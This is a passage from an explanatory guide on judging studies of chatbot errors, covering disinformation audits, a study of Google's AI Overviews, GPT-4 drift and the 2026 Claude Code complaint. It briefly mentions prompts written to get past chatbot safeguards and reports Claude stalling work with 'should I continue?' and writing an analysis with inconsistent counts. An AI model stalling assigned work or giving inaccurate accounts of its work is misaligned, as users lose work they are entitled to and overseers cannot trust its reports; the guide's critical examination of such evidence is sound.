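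Results also depend on how researchers record the answer. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) compared the probabilities that seven models gave to "walk" and "drive" as the next word, using six wordings of the question. Six models gave "walk" the higher probability every time. GPT-OSS-120B favoured "drive" on all six wordings, yet it had chosen to drive in only one of Opper's ten runs. Hiding or changing the distance moved every model towards "drive", which suggests that the models rely on a rule that short trips are for walking.

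Some people suspected that humans would fail as well, so Opper had the survey company Rapidata put the same forced choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5 per cent chose to drive, the correct answer. Wunderlich wrote that this beat 48 of the 53 models, but his own results put only 46 below it. He also wrote that GPT-5, with seven right answers out of ten, was about as reliable as the average person. But GPT-5's score measures how consistently one model answered, and the survey can't measure a person's consistency because each person had a single try. The 71.5 per cent might have been right every time and the others never. The survey does show that a wrong answer alone doesn't prove a failing unique to machines.

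Not all newer models solved the problem. Opper's later poll of 50 models, *I want to wash my car*, was online by June 2026, and 36 of its 49 votes were for walking. Votes can also misrepresent the answers. In another poll, Opper recorded Claude Opus 4.7 as voting to walk, although its explanation concluded that "you must drive it there". In the original test, Sonar got credit for choosing to drive, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing food pollutes.

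None of these tests covers GPT-6, and a right answer from a new model would now be less informative than in early 2026. The question and its solution are all over the web, where a model can encounter them in training or through a search. In one poll on Opper's site, Sonar Pro answered correctly and cited the viral test in its explanation. A new test should use an unfamiliar question with the same catch, such as whether to carry a broken lamp to the repair shop next door or save effort by going empty-handed.

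## Designing and judging a systematic test

An audit avoids the selection problems of screenshots and user reports, because the testers choose their questions in advance and count every answer. But the result can still depend on how they word the questions, which product they test, how they grade the answers and what they publish.

Two audits from spring 2025 tested whether chatbots repeat false claims from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian propaganda, and got very different results. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks online falsehoods, reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of their replies. A few weeks later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues,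 2025) found that 5 per cent of replies from four chatbots supported a false claim.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Runs | One of each prompt per chatbot | Eight of each question per chatbot, half in Manchester and half in Bern |
| Total replies | 450 | 416 |
| What counts as a case | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | Confirming the claim |
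| Cases | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Replies that cite the network | 12.4% | 8.2% |

The two audits' figures are much closer for how often chatbots cited the network, which a grader can check by looking at the links. Most of the gap in the headline rates therefore probably comes from how the two teams worded their questions and judged the replies.

### Which questions

NewsGuard tested every chatbot on every claim using three kinds of prompt. An "innocent" prompt is a neutral question about the claim. A "leading" prompt is a request for details that assumes the claim is true. A "malign" prompt is written to elicit misinformation, sometimes with instructions meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

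The headline rate combines all three types of prompt. Suppose the chatbots repeated the claim in 5 per cent of replies to innocent prompts, 25 per cent of replies to leading ones and 70 per cent of replies to malign ones (invented figures). The average would be 33 per cent, although a person who asked neutrally would get the false claim only one time in 20. A rate of 33 per cent for every type would give the same average but be much worse for ordinary users. NewsGuard's report gives only the combined rate, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the actual results.

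Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral questions, such as whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. He had not, and it was never available in Ukraine. NewsGuard assumed the ban in its question, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots it tested repeated the claim.

NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* calls the company's leading and malign prompts "a feature, not a bug". NewsGuard says it has seen all three kinds of use in practice, including people who cite a chatbot's answer to a loaded question as support for a false claim. That is a good reason to test all three, but not to weight them equally in an average, because nobody has shown that a third of real users are propagandists. The malign prompts also differ from the others in measuring whether a chatbot will write propaganda for someone who wants it.

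Alyukov and colleagues didn't ask questions typical of ordinary use either. They took five from NewsGuard and wrote five about obscure stories that only Pravda sites had carried, such as one about 13 Pentagon-run biological laboratories in Armenia. Only three were about well-known claims. They also told the chatbots to begin with "yes" or "no", then explain and list their sources. A request for sources may make a chatbot check more carefully than it would for a casual question, which would lower the rate.

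Testers can greatly change the results by choosing better-known or more obscure claims. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that when NewsGuard asked about the Bucha massacre, which the world's press had covered at length, every chatbot except DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity. An audit of only such questions would have found almost no problems.

On its methodology page, NewsGuard attributes differing results to timing, saying that a test run weeks later may find fewer failures because fact-checks appear and companies update their models. This could explain part of the gap, since Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April, almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published. NewsGuard also says it tests claims in the month they are spreading. But its March audit drew on claims that the network had pushed between April 2022 and February 2025, so many of the fact-checks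 may already have been available.

### How many questions, and how many runs of each

Before looking for reasons why two results differ, it is worth checking whether luck could explain the difference. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent replies, the usual formula is:

95% confidence interval = *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If testers repeated an audit many times with fresh samples, about 95 per cent of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. The formula gives 29 to 38 per cent for NewsGuard and 3 to 7 per cent for Alyukov and colleagues, so luck is a very poor explanation for the difference between their results.

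But the formula makes both results look more precise than they are, because replies to the same question tend to be alike, a pattern statisticians call clustering. Alyukov and colleagues' appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* shows strong clustering, with all 34 replies that cited the network coming from five of the 13 questions. Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, cited a Pravda site all eight times on three questions and four times on a fourth. Grok-2 accounted for the other six replies, on a single question. The remaining 47 combinations of chatbot and question produced no citations of the network.

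After the first run or two of a question, the later runs added very little information. A standard formula gives the number of independent replies that would be worth as much as the clustered ones:

effective sample = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

*m* is the number of runs in each group, and *ρ* (rho) measures how alike the runs in a group are. It is 1 if runs of the same question always agree, and 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different questions. The counts in the appendix imply that *ρ* is about 0.87 for citations, so the 416 replies give only about as much information as 60 independent ones. The interval around 8 per cent widens from about ±2.6 to about ±7 percentage points.

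The replies in NewsGuard's audits are also clustered, with 30 for each false claim. But even if clustering cut each audit's effective sample size to a seventh of the number of replies, the two intervals for repeated claims would still not overlap.

Someone who can collect 400 replies and wants an overall failure rate should therefore ask 400 different questions once each. Asking 40 questions ten times each would give only as much information as 73 independent replies if *ρ* were 0.5. Repeated runs have other uses, such as measuring how consistent a chatbot is. Alyukov and colleagues found that pairs of Gemini's replies to the same question disagreed about whether the false claim was true 17 per cent of the time, on average, compared with 3 to 4 per cent for the other three chatbots. Opper's ten runs of the car-wash question likewise showed which models answered it reliably, but they tested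 only one question.

The formula for the confidence interval fails when a test finds no cases, because it gives an interval of zero width. The rule of three applies instead. The chance of seeing no cases in *n* independent tries falls to 5 per cent when the true rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. So no cases in 100 tries means the rate is probably below about 3 per cent, and no cases in 1,000 means it is probably below 0.3 per cent.

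The three questions about well-known claims produced 96 replies, none of which cited a Pravda site. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3 per cent for the true rate. But these replies are also clustered, because they came from only 12 combinations of chatbot and question. If the repeated runs were nearly identical, *n* is closer to 12 and the limit rises to about 25 per cent. A test would need many more than three well-known claims to show that chatbots handle such claims safely.

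### Which product

Alyukov and colleagues typed their questions into the chatbots' ordinary web pages because they wanted the replies the public gets. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), by the American broadcaster NPR, describes a more recent audit of this kind, which NPR ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. NewsGuard's staff entered 30 questions by hand into six consumer chatbots with web access. The questions covered 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran, each put once neutrally and once in a leading form, with no malign prompts. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time.

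NPR also put the questions to four search engines, which let readers compare them with the chatbots. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. On this stricter definition, the search engines failed more often than the chatbots but less often than the AI summaries above search results. A newspaper that tested only chatbots could have run the same results under an alarming headline about a quarter of answers being wrong, without mentioning that search engines did worse.

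Testing the app also matters because it can behave differently from the API, as Wang and colleagues and Kirgis and colleagues found. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) used conversations designed to draw harmful content out of four companies' products. ChatGPT produced such content in 62 per cent of attempts through the API but 38 per cent in the app. Gemini's rate was 62 per cent through the API and 67 per cent in the app. An audit that used only APIs would have missed Meta AI, which had no public API at the time. Its app, which blocks many requests before the model can answer, produced harmful content in 5 per cent of attempts.

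The totals imply 60 attempts for each system, so the difference for ChatGPT is 24 points, give or take about 17. Gemini's 5-point difference could easily be chance. It is unclear whether the app's filters or a change of model made the ChatGPT app safer, because the app did not run the model that the researchers had tested through the API. It mostly used a smaller one and sometimes a stronger one. The result is still useful to a parent who wants to know what the app will tell a child.

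Testing apps has drawbacks. Typing questions by hand keeps the sample small, the tester can't choose or even see every setting, and Kirgis and colleagues note that companies often update their products without announcing it. An API test is better for a researcher who wants to change one thing and keep everything else the same.

Pooling results across products can also hide the separate scores that someone choosing a chatbot needs. Steel and colleagues give an overall rate of 35 per cent, but the individual systems ranged from under 2 per cent to about two-thirds. NewsGuard's March audit reported only pooled figures. The company argued that naming the worst performer would draw attention away from an industry-wide problem, but NewsGuard (2025) published scores for named chatbots that September.

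### Who grades, and what counts as a case

People graded the replies in all three disinformation audits, but they followed different rules. NewsGuard counts a reply as misinformation if it repeats the false claim "authoritatively or only with a caveat urging caution". Alyukov and colleagues counted only replies that confirmed the claim.

An earlier NewsGuard audit shows how much a rule about caveats can change the result. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*, 152 of 570 replies in that audit contained the false claims and another 29 repeated them with a disclaimer. Counting the replies with disclaimers raises the rate from 27 to 32 per cent. Sadeghi, who edits NewsGuard's coverage of AI, gives the higher figure in her article.

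Replies that neither repeat nor refute the claim cause a similar problem. NewsGuard's March figure of 33 per cent left out the 18 per cent of replies in which the chatbot gave no answer. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) includes such non-responses in its figure of 24 per cent for claims from the same network. Including them in March would have raised that month's figure to 52 per cent, so the published figures of 33 and 24 per cent are not comparable.

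Under NewsGuard's published rule, a reply that classifies a false claim as misinformation counts as a debunk. A reply that gives only a vaguer warning, such as a suggestion to treat the claim with caution, still counts as misinformation. Alyukov and colleagues are therefore only partly right to accuse NewsGuard of lumping together false claims that chatbots repeated and claims that they flagged as disinformation.

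There is a reasonable argument for counting those replies as failures. NPR describes one reply to a question about whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. A reader who stopped after the first paragraph would have been misinformed, though one who read to the end might have become suspicious.

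NPR graded each reply on three questions: whether it began by correcting the claim, whether it accurately examined the claim or its source at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. A reply was a debunk if all three answers were yes, a complete failure if all three were no, and "muddled" otherwise. NPR counted muddled replies as failures when it assessed the chatbots. Google objected that many of the "failed" responses had provided useful context and links. Testers can best answer such objections by publishing the counts for all three categories, so that readers can decide for themselves whether muddled replies are failures.

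Even with a clear rule, graders make mistakes. If someone has measured how often they do, this formula corrects for it:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) ÷ (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

The false positive rate is the share of good replies that the grader wrongly marks as bad, and the false negative rate is the share of bad replies that the grader misses. Suppose a grader marks 9 per cent of replies as bad, with a false positive rate of 3 per cent and a false negative rate of 10 per cent. The corrected rate is (0.09 − 0.03) ÷ (1 − 0.03 − 0.10), or about 7 per cent. If the grader had marked only 3 per cent as bad, the corrected rate would be zero. As with CLTR's count of incidents, the grader needs to be checked on an especially large number of replies when the behaviour is rare.

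### What the testers publish and what they conclude

Alyukov and colleagues published all 13 questions and put their materials in a public archive. NewsGuard published a few examples, its grading rule and combined results. It offers researchers "fresher" claims and prompts on request, but those can't be used to check the March figure. Alyukov and colleagues exaggerate slightly when they say that NewsGuard gave no coding scheme, but they are right that it did not publish the full set of prompts.

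Testers can publish most of their questions and hold back a similar set for the next test. Once companies have seen the questions, repeating the test may measure only how well they have patched those particular answers. After NPR showed Microsoft the searches on which Bing's AI summaries had failed, those searches stopped producing a summary, and Google said that some of its answers had also changed.

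NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in a high failure rate, because it sells AI companies a product for guarding against false claims, as Sadeghi's article mentions. This is another reason to want the individual replies, though it doesn't make the 33 per cent wrong.

The two teams also disagree about why chatbots repeat these claims. NewsGuard blames "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with propaganda so that large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots, absorb it. Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have written little, so a chatbot searching the web finds mostly bad ones. They argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations across all kinds of question. But almost all the citations came from questions about obscure claims.

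That pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because a propagandist who floods the web would also succeed first where few other sources cover a topic. Sadeghi accepts that data voids matter but says that propagandists exploit them. Her example is Jepp Hansen, a nonexistent Danish F-16 instructor whom Russian state media reported killed in Ukraine in January 2025. The propagandists created this void themselves by inventing a person no reliable source had written about, and several chatbots repeated the lie.

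Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda sites copy pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, whereas a campaign to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, but they concede that they can't rule one out. Their audit is good evidence that neutral questions seldom led these four chatbots to endorse the claims. Finding the cause would require an experiment, such as asking the same questions with the Pravda sites removed from the search results.

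### An AI grader and 4,326 searches

Both disinformation audits were small enough for people to read every reply. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to run a much larger test of Google's AI Overviews, two years after the advice about glue and rocks. Its April 2026 article, *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?*, reported that the overviews were accurate about nine times out of ten. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model wrote the overviews, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85 to 91 per cent.

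The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI compiled to test its models. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives the example of a question about which river runs west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. The overview found the right tourism website but named the Neuse instead of the Little River.

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) explains how Oumi, Webb's company, graded the overviews. Software ran each search in a browser, took a screenshot of the overview, converted it to text and collected the passages it cited. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared the overview's answer with the correct one, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked whether the cited passages supported each claim.

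Webb's breakdown for Gemini 3 covers only 1,609 of the questions, because Oumi dropped any overview unless all its citations pointed to specific passages that the software could find. With 9 per cent wrong out of 1,609, the interval is roughly 7.6 to 10.4 per cent. Chance therefore adds little uncertainty, but the interval doesn't account for the missing questions. If Google's model makes more mistakes when its sources are hard to trace, for instance, the 9 per cent figure would be too low.

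Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, that one AI had graded another and that the questions don't resemble what people search for. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026) sets out these objections more fully.

On the first objection, Webb replies that Google has made its own corrected version of SimpleQA, and that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about 3 percentage points. He presents this as a small difference. But an error in the answer key works like a false positive, because the grader marks a right answer wrong. If that happened to 3 per cent of right answers, the correction formula would reduce the error rate from 9 to about 6 per cent, removing a third of the reported errors. That change is larger than the margin of ±1.4 points.

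On the second point, Webb answers that AI grading is standard practice, including at Google, and that researchers can allow for a grader's mistakes if they measure them. He is right in principle, but the check he describes was very small. On 25 accurate overviews, HallOumi produced no false positives and had a false-negative rate of about 3 per cent. By the rule of three, finding no false positives in 25 overviews is compatible with a true rate of up to 12 per cent. Counting the roughly 75 separate claims in those overviews would lower that limit to about 4 per cent, if the claims were independent.

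More importantly, GPT-5 produced the 9 per cent, not HallOumi. Webb says that people checked GPT-5's judgements too, though he calls the grader GPT-4 in that passage, and he gives no error rate for it. Google's objection, as Ortiz reports it, also names HallOumi as the model that judged accuracy, so both sides argued about the wrong grader.

HallOumi's grading affects Oumi's other main finding, that only 39 per cent of the overviews were both correct and fully supported by their sources. An overview failed if even one claim lacked support, which is a demanding standard when the average overview makes three claims. The sources supported 67 per cent of the individual claims.

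A few weeks later, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected overviews for searches that were trending on Google and split them into 98,020 claims. They found that the cited pages failed to support 11 per cent, compared with Oumi's 33 per cent. The two studies used different searches and gave their graders different evidence. Xu and colleagues collected the content of the cited pages, while Oumi gave its grader the cited passage, the page title and the web address. A claim supported by another paragraph of the same page would therefore look unsupported to Oumi's grader. An unsupported claim also isn't necessarily false. In most of Xu and colleagues' unsupported cases, the text they could retrieve didn't mention the claim, and only 4.1 per cent of all claims conflicted with the source.

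Oumi also compared the two Gemini models on the questions that had usable overviews in both rounds, but there were only 158. Wrong answers fell from about 17 (11 per cent) to about nine (6 per cent). If the two rounds are treated as separate samples, the fall is 5 percentage points, give or take 6, so it could be chance.

The questions were the same in both rounds, so Oumi could make a better comparison by counting how many answers went from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. If Gemini 3 corrected eight answers and spoiled none, two equally accurate models would produce a split that lopsided less than 1 per cent of the time. If it corrected 17 and spoiled nine, they would do so about 17 per cent of the time. Webb gives only the totals, which are consistent with both cases.

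The same 158 questions provide better evidence that the answers became less well supported. The share of overviews that were correct but contained an unsupported claim rose from 37 to 56 per cent, a rise of 19 points, give or take 11. In Webb's breakdown these are shares of all 158 overviews, though The Decoder reports them as shares of the *correct* answers. Among correct answers, the share rose from about 42 to 60 per cent.

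### From 9 per cent to millions of errors an hour

Google's third objection, that SimpleQA doesn't resemble real searches, matters most for the claim that spread most widely. The Times wrote that Google, which handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, was giving tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. TechSpot put it at more than 57 million. Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour, and a tenth of that is 57 million.

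This sum assumes that every search produces an overview, but many don't. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches from a location in the United States in March and April 2026, and only 13.7 per cent produced one. Among searches phrased as questions, 64.7 per cent did. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) gives a figure of up to 225 billion wrong overviews a year. That is half of 9 per cent of 5 trillion, so Chandler apparently assumed that half of all searches produce an overview.

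| Searches with an overview | Overviews that are wrong | Wrong overviews an hour |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 57 million |
| Half | 9% | 26 million |
| 13.7% | 9% | 7 million |
| 13.7% | 1% (invented) | 0.8 million |

Trending searches aren't a random sample of all searches either, so 13.7 per cent is only a rough guide, though a better starting point than 100 per cent.

The error rate is even less certain. OpenAI kept a question in SimpleQA only if GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 had got it wrong, so the set excludes questions they found easy. Someone who searches for the capital of France is much less likely to get a wrong answer than someone who asks about the rivers near Goldsboro. But OpenAI also chose questions with one undisputed answer that doesn't change over time, and designed the set to test models without web access. Overviews may do worse on breaking news or on medical questions where the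 sources disagree. Oumi graded only the answer to the question, so an overview marked "correct" could still contain other mistakes.

Webb doesn't really answer this objection. Google's corrected version of SimpleQA contains about a quarter of the original questions, so similar scores on the two sets can't show that either resembles ordinary searches. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that Google's point was "somewhat valid". But he defended outside tests and Oumi's use of the ordinary search page, since researchers have no API for the overviews.

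Oumi's test is good evidence that AI Overviews got roughly one in ten hard factual questions wrong in February 2026, or perhaps somewhat fewer if the answer key contained errors. The claim of "tens of millions" of errors an hour goes well beyond that evidence. But Google produces so many overviews that even a 1 per cent error rate could mean hundreds of thousands of wrong ones an hour. To measure the real error rate, somebody would have to grade a random sample of the overviews that people see. Google could do that, but David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz that the company had not published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy figures.

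## Testing whether a model has got worse

To show that a model has got worse, somebody has to compare two rates, and any other difference between the two tests can look like a decline. A fair comparison keeps four things the same on both dates:

- The questions, since harder ones lower the score of a model that hasn't changed.
- The settings, such as effort level, temperature, memory and web search.
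- The harness, down to its version number, unless the harness is the suspect.
- The grader, who should ideally mark old and new answers together without knowing which are which.

Showing that a model has got worse also takes enough runs. Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of 50 tasks in March and 50 per cent of 50 tasks in June. The margin of error on that difference is about ±19 points, so chance could easily explain the fall. Each test would need about 2,100 tasks to distinguish a 3-point fall from chance, and even then the comparison would miss a real fall of that size half the time.

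The baseline is the hardest part to supply afterwards. Most people who feel that a model has declined are comparing this week's sessions with their memory of earlier ones, and they may have moved on to harder work since. A useful baseline is one recorded before anyone suspected a decline. It should include the full answers as well as the scores, so that a new grader can mark them again.

### ChatGPT in 2023

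A tester can sometimes create the baseline later. By mid-2023 many users were convinced that GPT-4 had declined, and OpenAI still offered both the March and June versions through the API. Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave both versions the same questions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). One task was to think step by step and decide whether a number such as 17,077 is prime. The June version did far worse on this task, and the paper was widely shared as proof of the decline.

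Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have got full marks. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the result reversed, because the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". On a code-writing task, the June version lost marks for adding text around its programs, because the original researchers checked only whether the output would run unedited.

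Narayanan and Kapoor argued more broadly that a change in a model's behaviour doesn't mean it has lost an ability. A model gets its abilities mainly from a first stage of training that takes months, and companies don't repeat that stage for an update. The cheaper training that follows affects which abilities the model shows in response to a given prompt. So a lower score on one prompt may mean only that the model now needs a different prompt.

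Chen and colleagues then revised their test to include 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0 per cent in March to 51.1 per cent in June. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, so the March version can't have been just guessing "prime". The two teams probably disagreed because they chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with a factor below 30, to remove shortcuts. About 95 per cent of the composite numbers in their range have such a factor, so they had removed nearly all those that a quick check would identify. The March version worked through some steps, in answers averaging 638 characters, and could identify many of these. The June version ignored the instruction to think step by step and answered in about four characters.

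So GPT-4 had become worse at this task with this prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor called all the versions tested "equally awful", which understated how well the March version did. They were right that nobody had shown a loss of ability, but they hadn't shown that the model still had it. To show that, they would have needed a prompt that got the June version to work through the steps again. They also accepted that the distinction between lost ability and changed behaviour is little comfort to someone whose software has stopped working.

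The study didn't show a general decline, because GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent on the same questions. That July, OpenAI said most metrics had improved but "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

### Monitoring a model continuously

Repeating a long test every hour is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to detect changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token back, along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. Those probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers average them over 24 hourly requests, compare the result with the next 24, and flag a change only if the difference is far outside the usual variation.

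They monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses at which companies offer models through an API) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for repeating a set of algebra questions. But only 23 per cent of the endpoints they reached through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned the probabilities used in the checks.

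*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the text of the answer. It searches for prompts for which two first words are almost exactly equally likely. Even at temperature 0, the model sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other, much as the answers about Richard Feynman diverged over his birthplace. A tiny change to the model makes one word more likely, and from then on only that word appears.

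The researchers sampled each of five such prompts 50 times at the start and three times a day afterwards. If the two words are equally likely, all three samples will be the same word a quarter of the time by chance, so one prompt on one day isn't enough. The researchers counted a change only if the average across the prompts shifted and stayed shifted for at least four days. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed in this way. In one of the eight cases, the provider, Together AI, had redirected requests for an old Mistral model to an entirely different one, as its public changelog confirms.

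These methods show that a model has changed, but not whether it has got worse. Both also query the bare model through the API, so they would miss a fault in an app's own software. Marginlab, which runs a daily tracker, avoids that problem by testing Claude Code itself on 50 programming tasks. But according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the smallest change it can detect is 13.8 percentage points with one day's tasks, 4.8 with a week's and 2.3 with four weeks'. It could easily miss a small fault that lasts a few days.

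### The Claude Code complaint

In early April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, filed a complaint on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. She wrote that Claude could no longer "be trusted to perform complex engineering". Similar complaints had been growing in number for weeks, but hers included an unusual amount of data.

The data were Ben Vanik's. They covered 6,852 Claude Code sessions between 30 January and 1 April, with 234,760 tool calls, which are steps such as reading a file, editing one or running a command. In Vanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), which Claude wrote from his logs, the main finding is that Claude had stopped reading code before changing it. It read 6.6 files for every edit up to 12 February, but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The weekly figures show when the fall took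 place:

| Week starting | Files read per edit | Anthropic's changes that week |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | Releases Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Makes "adaptive thinking" the default |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Lowers the default effort; begins hiding thinking |
| 9 March | 2.2 | Finishes hiding thinking |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
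| 23 March | 2.0 | Introduces the caching bug |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

These logs are much better evidence than a user's memory that the model used to be better, because Claude Code saved them automatically, before Vanik had any reason to prove a point, and counting reads and edits takes no judgement. Other measures also got worse. For example, he interrupted Claude 0.9 times per 1,000 tool calls in the early period and 5.9 times in the later one.

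Vanik's explanation was that Claude was thinking less, and that Anthropic had hidden this. Claude Code began to hide the model's thinking text in early March, with 1.5 per cent hidden on 5 March and all of it by 12 March. He estimated the length of the hidden text from the length of a signature attached to each block of thinking. In 7,146 blocks where he could see both, the two lengths were closely correlated (0.97). The estimated median length of the thinking text fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March.

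On these figures, most of the fall in thinking came before Anthropic hid any of it. Afterwards the estimate was about 600 characters, slightly higher than just before. Hiding the thinking could have concealed a cut, but it can't have caused one in February. In March, Anthropic lowered the default effort a day or two before it began to hide the thinking, so any effect of the lower effort on Claude's work would have seemed to result from the hiding.

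The data are also weak because they come from one person's projects, and his work changed during the period. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time. In early March he moved to five to ten or more, across ten projects, with agents starting other agents. That change alone could lower the number of reads per edit if the new projects involved more new code and had less existing code to consult. It can't explain the fall in February, but it makes every comparison with March less reliable.

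The baseline also rests on little data. Vanik's percentages imply only about 1,200 edits in the early period, compared with about 14,900 between 8 and 23 March. Within the early period the ratio ranged from 21.8, in a three-day partial week, to 5.2, so the starting figure of 6.6 is the average of a ratio that was already falling. Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.6 (Nonthinking)* gives 5 February as the model's release date, so the period may mix sessions from two models.

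Vanik had written a script that searched Claude's replies for phrases such as "should I continue?" and "known limitation", and forced Claude to keep working when it found one. The script caught 173 violations in the 17 days after 8 March and none before. This is the most striking number but the least useful, because he had added each phrase in response to a particular failure, so the list was bound to fit the period he took it from. It would be fairer to build the list from half of the March logs, then run it over the other half and the February logs.

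Some mistakes also seem to have gone uncaught because Claude wrote the analysis. The five categories of violation add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176, when both should total 173. The report also says that requests to the model rose 80-fold between February and March, from 1,498 to 119,341. The February count is very unlikely to be complete, since Vanik sent 5,608 prompts that month and each should need at least one request. At the end, Claude asks Anthropic to give it back its "ability to think". This isn't evidence, because Claude was summarising logs its angry user had given it.

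The complaint was therefore good evidence that something had changed in Vanik's use of Claude Code, fair evidence that other people doing similar work had the same trouble, and poor evidence about the cause.

### Anthropic's reply of 6 April

On Monday 6 April the complaint reached the front page of Hacker News, a forum for programmers, under the title *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*. About four hours later Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that hiding the thinking was "a UI-only change" that had no effect on how much the model thought. He said the change might have confused the analysis, because the saved logs no longer contained the thinking.

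He named two other changes that could have mattered. On 9 February, with Opus 4.6, Anthropic had turned on adaptive thinking by default, so that the model decided how long to think instead of having a fixed budget. On 3 March, Anthropic had lowered the default effort to medium. Cherny said that users had seen a notice about this and could switch back. One user replied that he hadn't known about the new default until the output quality "nosedived", and that he had lost about a day's work.

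Cherny's point about the logs was fair, but the missing text couldn't have affected the count of files read and edited. His two changes also fitted the data better than Vanik's explanation, because one of them dated from February.

The reply was incomplete, though. Within hours, another user sent Cherny five sessions in which Claude had invented facts, including a version number and a list of software packages. Cherny found that every request had been sent at high effort, so the new default was not the cause. The turns with invented facts contained no thinking, while those with deep thinking were correct. He suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little thinking, and suggested switching it off. One user wrote that this made a huge difference, but another wrote that he was still getting similarly poor results.

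A bug that nobody at Anthropic had yet identified was also making some sessions worse that day. Cherny's explanation was therefore incomplete, even if everything he wrote was true as far as he knew. According to InfoQ (2026), some users later said the company's first response had left them feeling "gaslit". On 7 April Anthropic put the default effort back to high.

### Six tasks against thirty

By then people were looking for anything that would prove the decline. On 12 April BridgeMind, which runs a set of programming tests called BridgeBench, posted on X that "CLAUDE OPUS 4.6 IS NERFED". "Nerfed" is a gaming term for deliberately weakened. The model's accuracy on BridgeBench's hallucination test had fallen from 83.3 to 68.3 per cent in a week, and its rank had dropped from second to tenth.

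The computer scientist Paul Calcraft found the flaw in the comparison, according to *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* (Okoth, 2026). The earlier score came from six tasks and the new one from thirty. On the six tasks in both tests, the score fell from 87.6 to 85.4 per cent. Most of that drop came from one extra fabrication, and BridgeMind had run each task only once.

(Calcraft's figure of 87.6 per cent is for the same six tasks to which BridgeMind gave 83.3, so he was presumably using a different score from the same test. The comparison between his two figures still holds.)

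The other 24 tasks can account for nearly all of the fall. If accuracy on the original six stayed at 83.3 per cent, the new tasks need only have averaged about 65 per cent to bring the total down to 68.3:

(6 × 83.3 + 24 × 64.6) ÷ 30 ≈ 68.3

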